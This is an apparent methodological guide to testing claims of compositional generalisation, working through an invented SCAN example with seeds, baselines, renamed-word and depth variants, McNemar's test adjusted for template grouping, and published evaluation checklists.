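| 1. Scoring and data | A scoring fault or leaked test items produced the score |
| 2. Several seeds | The score came from one lucky run |
| 3. Crippled or blind baseline | The test is so easy that a model without the necessary parts or information would pass |
| 4. Grouped errors | The average hides a kind of item that the model usually gets wrong |
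| 5. Renamed words | The model relies on what it already knew about the held-out words |
| 6. Changed format | The model relies on one notation |
| 7. New depth | The model has learned patterns of a fixed size |
| 8. Second benchmark | The method suits only one benchmark |
| 9. Internal test | The model gets the answers without representing and combining the parts |

Scoring comes first because a fault there would spoil every later comparison. Seeds come next because a difference between two versions of a test is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs. Grouping errors takes almost no work, but it is more informative with several runs and a baseline to compare. None of these four checks needs new test items. The next three need new data and more fine-tuning, and a second benchmark needs a new task. An internal test takes the most work, and the earlier results help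 to decide what to look for.

In the example, the team rescores the answers ignoring spacing, and the score stays at 99.5%. The team finds no test commands in the fine-tuning data. It can't search the pretraining data, so it will have to use the renamed words to guard against memorised answers.

Five more runs score between 97.8% and 99.6%, and the average of all six is 99.1%. Six runs are also enough for a simple comparison of two set-ups. If the set-ups are equally good, the probability that one of them wins all six comparisons is 2/2⁶, or about 3%. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered study of compositional generalisation, gives this as the lowest p-value possible with its six initialisations. With five runs the probability would be 2/2⁵, or about 6%, so even winning every comparison would not meet the usual 5% threshold.

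For the baseline, the team fine-tunes the model on commands with their words in random order. This model scores 12%, so a high score on the test requires word order. The 39 errors show no pattern, and they fall on different commands in each run.

Grouping can also explain a held-out score that looks too good. *Panini* (2026), which describes a grammar for robot designs, reports a lower average error on held-out designs than on familiar ones (0.012 against 0.061) in all five seeds. The held-out test was easier because a hard operation appeared in one training template and in none of the held-out ones. A difference in length could not explain the result, because at the one length found in both sets, the error on familiar designs was 14 times as high.

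### Four variants and their scores

The team then makes four variants with 1,000 test commands each and fine-tunes the model again for each one.

In the first, "jump" becomes "dax" and JUMP becomes DAX, and the model scores 97.0%. It scores 97.3% on a second made-up verb that appears in every kind of training command, so the small loss probably comes from the unfamiliar strings rather than the new combinations.

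The next variant keeps "dax" but asks for the actions in reverse order, from last to first, which loses no information.

To test new depth, the team links three commands, as in "dax and walk left and run", while training commands link at most two. The team never mixes "and" with "after" in one test command, because the result could have two readings. It also limits answers to 48 actions, the length of the longest training answer, so that length isn't confused with depth. The model scores 58%, and only 60% on three-command chains without "dax", so its difficulty is with the chains rather than the new verb.

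A colleague writes the last variant, with five more made-up verbs and new sentence patterns, and keeps it from the team until all the settings are final.

| Variant | Score | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" renamed "dax" | 97.0% | Supports the claim | The model doesn't need to know the word "jump" |
| Answers in reverse order | 94.0% | Unresolved | Most commands survive the change, but two kinds fail completely |
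| Three linked commands | 58.0% | Counts against the claim | The claim has to be limited to two linked commands |
| Withheld verbs | 96.0% | Supports the claim | The team did not just tune the model to "dax" |

It may seem odd to call 94% unresolved when the threshold is 90%. The reason lies in how the errors are distributed.

### Comparing answers item by item

The score fell by three points when the answers were reversed. Since the same 1,000 commands appear in both notations, the team can compare the answers one by one.

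| | Right in reverse order | Wrong in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Right in normal order | 930 | 40 |
| Wrong in normal order | 10 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 commands whose result changed. If the notation made no difference, a change would be equally likely in either direction, so one would expect about 25 each way. With b items going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

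χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18.

By chance, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 18 about once in 45,000 times.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. The plain version above exceeded the intended 5% false-alarm rate in 29% of the scenarios, but its rate was never higher than 5.4%. The "mid-p" version, which uses exact probabilities, never exceeded 5%. They advise against the version with a continuity correction because it misses too many real differences.

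The number of items needed depends on how many results change. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of items that change) / (difference in score)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. If 5% of the items change, about 440 items are enough to detect a three-point difference, but a one-point difference needs about 3,900.

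Item-by-item comparison also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Typically, a model's average score changed by 0.7 percentage points, while its scores on individual questions changed by an average of 6.8 points.

The model had to learn each notation separately, so the difference might come from the training runs rather than the notation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test for a similar purpose, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. Here the team could compare two training runs that use the same notation but different seeds. If that comparison often gave a statistic near 18, variation between training runs could explain the result without the notation.

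Making several comparisons also increases the chance of a false alarm. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which compares five language models on the same 100 questions, corrects for this with Holm's method. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on.

### Items from the same template

McNemar's test treats the 50 changes as 50 independent pieces of evidence. But the team made its commands from 50 templates, such as

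dax around [direction] thrice and [verb] around [direction] thrice.

With two directions in each gap and five verbs, a template produces 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 commands. These commands are nearly identical, so a model that fails on one will probably fail on the rest.

In the example, all 40 commands that went from right to wrong come from two templates, the one above and its twin with "after". The ten that went from wrong to right come from ten different templates. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, faced the same problem when they compared patients' answers with those of relatives, because each pair of people answered many questions. They used a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues had developed for such data. If all templates have the same number of items, and dₖ is the number of items in template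 k that went from right to wrong minus the number that went the other way, then

χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ².

If the 50 changes came from 50 different templates, this would give 30²/50 = 18, as before. In the example it gives

χ² = 30² / (2 × 20² + 10 × 1²) = 900/810 ≈ 1.1,

which chance would exceed about 29% of the time. The team has found something closer to two failures than to 40. Both templates produce the longest answers in SCAN, so the obvious next step is to write more templates with long answers.

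The confidence interval changes too. If the 1,000 commands were independent, it would be 94.0% ± 1.5 points, safely above the 90% threshold. But if the other 20 errors are spread over 20 templates, an interval based on templates is 94.0% ± 5.4 points, or about 89% to 99%. This includes 90%, so the result is unresolved. Making more commands from the same 50 templates would hardly narrow the interval.

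Real benchmarks also have this problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that its standard error was three times as large after accounting for this grouping, and recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. Reynolds adds that a claim about new templates requires holding out whole templates. If the team adjusts its settings using some commands from a template and tests on other commands from the same template, the score provides little evidence about performance on new templates.

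Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library for comparing models that accounts for pairs and groups. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the generalised linear mixed model, a more flexible method that also estimates how hard each item is.

### Overfitting to the variants

A variant stops being an independent test once a team uses its score to improve the model. Suppose the team responds to the 58% by adding chains of three commands to the training data, and the score rises to 95%. The model may now be more useful, but the 95% doesn't support the original claim, because chains of three are no longer new to the model. Testing that claim on the improved model would require chains of four.

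Withholding one variant, as the colleague did, protects against this only for the kind of change that variant contains. The withheld verbs would not reveal that the team had tuned its model to a particular notation. If the team adjusts the model after seeing the score on the withheld variant, it needs to withhold a new one for the next test.

A grammar that generates sentences and answers together makes new variants of a benchmark easy to produce. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* uses one to produce versions of SCAN, COGS and SLOG. Its 120 versions of SCAN also show how to control other differences, such as answer length. The average answer has between 17.1 and 18.0 symbols in all but one of the training sets, and the paper draws no conclusions from that one alone.

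An outside body can also keep the test data. According to Defense One (2026), NIST runs a voluntary programme in which developers' models process data that the models have not seen and are not supposed to be trained on. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

The report should also include the variants that the model failed. Suppose a model that relies on a shortcut has a 20% chance of passing each variant. If a team tries ten independent variants, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the team reports only one success, readers can't tell how much it means.

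### Published checklists

The best-known checklist for studies of generalisation is the GenBench evaluation card, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, developed from a review of 449 papers. It classifies an experiment in five ways. For the jump split in the invented example, the entries would be:

- motivation: intrinsic (whether the model learned the task as intended);
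- type of generalisation: compositional;
- shift in the data: covariate (the inputs change, but the right answer to a given input doesn't);
- source of the shift: fully generated data;
- place of the shift: between fine-tuning and test.

The card can show a mismatch between a study's aim and its design. More than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used generated or artificially divided data, which may provide little evidence about practical use. But the card describes the experiment without assessing the result, so it would be the same if the model had scored 1%.

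The checklist by Bean and colleagues covers more of the procedure, including scoring, leaked test items, uncertainty and error analysis, but it is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Bean and colleagues applied it to the school maths benchmark GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid, although its designers had done no error analysis and its questions had probably leaked into training data. Anyone interpreting a particular model's score on GSM8K would still have to check whether that model was trained on the leaked questions.

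Reynolds's procedure is the closest to this one because it starts with a claim and fixes the criteria in advance. However, it is meant for AI evaluation in general and doesn't list the shortcuts specific to compositional tests. Some guidance, such as the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run evaluations but explicitly excludes how to interpret the results.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that lets a team avoid these demands only if it claims just that its system behaved in a certain way on one occasion. A claim that a model has an ability does not qualify, because it implies that the model will behave similarly in future.

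### When only some checks are affordable

A team that runs out of time or money can stop at any point, as long as it says which explanations remain open. Bean and colleagues similarly ask benchmark designers to explain every item on the checklist that they skip. The invented team never reached the last two checks, so its report might read:

> Over six runs, the model averaged 99.1% on SCAN's jump split (range 97.8% to 99.6%). It can use a new verb, including a made-up one, in commands with up to two parts, but it is unreliable with three (58%). Results with reversed answers are inconclusive (94%, from 50 templates). The team has not tried a second benchmark or examined the model's activations, so it does not know whether the method works elsewhere or how the model finds its answers.

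The range shows how much scores vary between training runs, while a confidence interval based on templates shows uncertainty about new kinds of command. According to the guidelines in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture.

If there is money for only one variant, renamed words are usually the best choice for a pretrained model. For a network trained from scratch, new names make no real difference, so testing new depth or a changed format will reveal more. Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can't retrain it or see its activations, but can still check the scoring, group the errors and test the model on renamed words or longer commands.

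A team that lacks the resources for an internal test can run a less demanding experiment. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) proposes giving a few training items answers that break the rules. If the model still answers those items according to the rules, it has evidently not just memorised its training examples. If it gives the rule-breaking answers, the result is harder to interpret, because a model could learn both the rules and the exceptions, as English speakers do when they say "walked" but "went".
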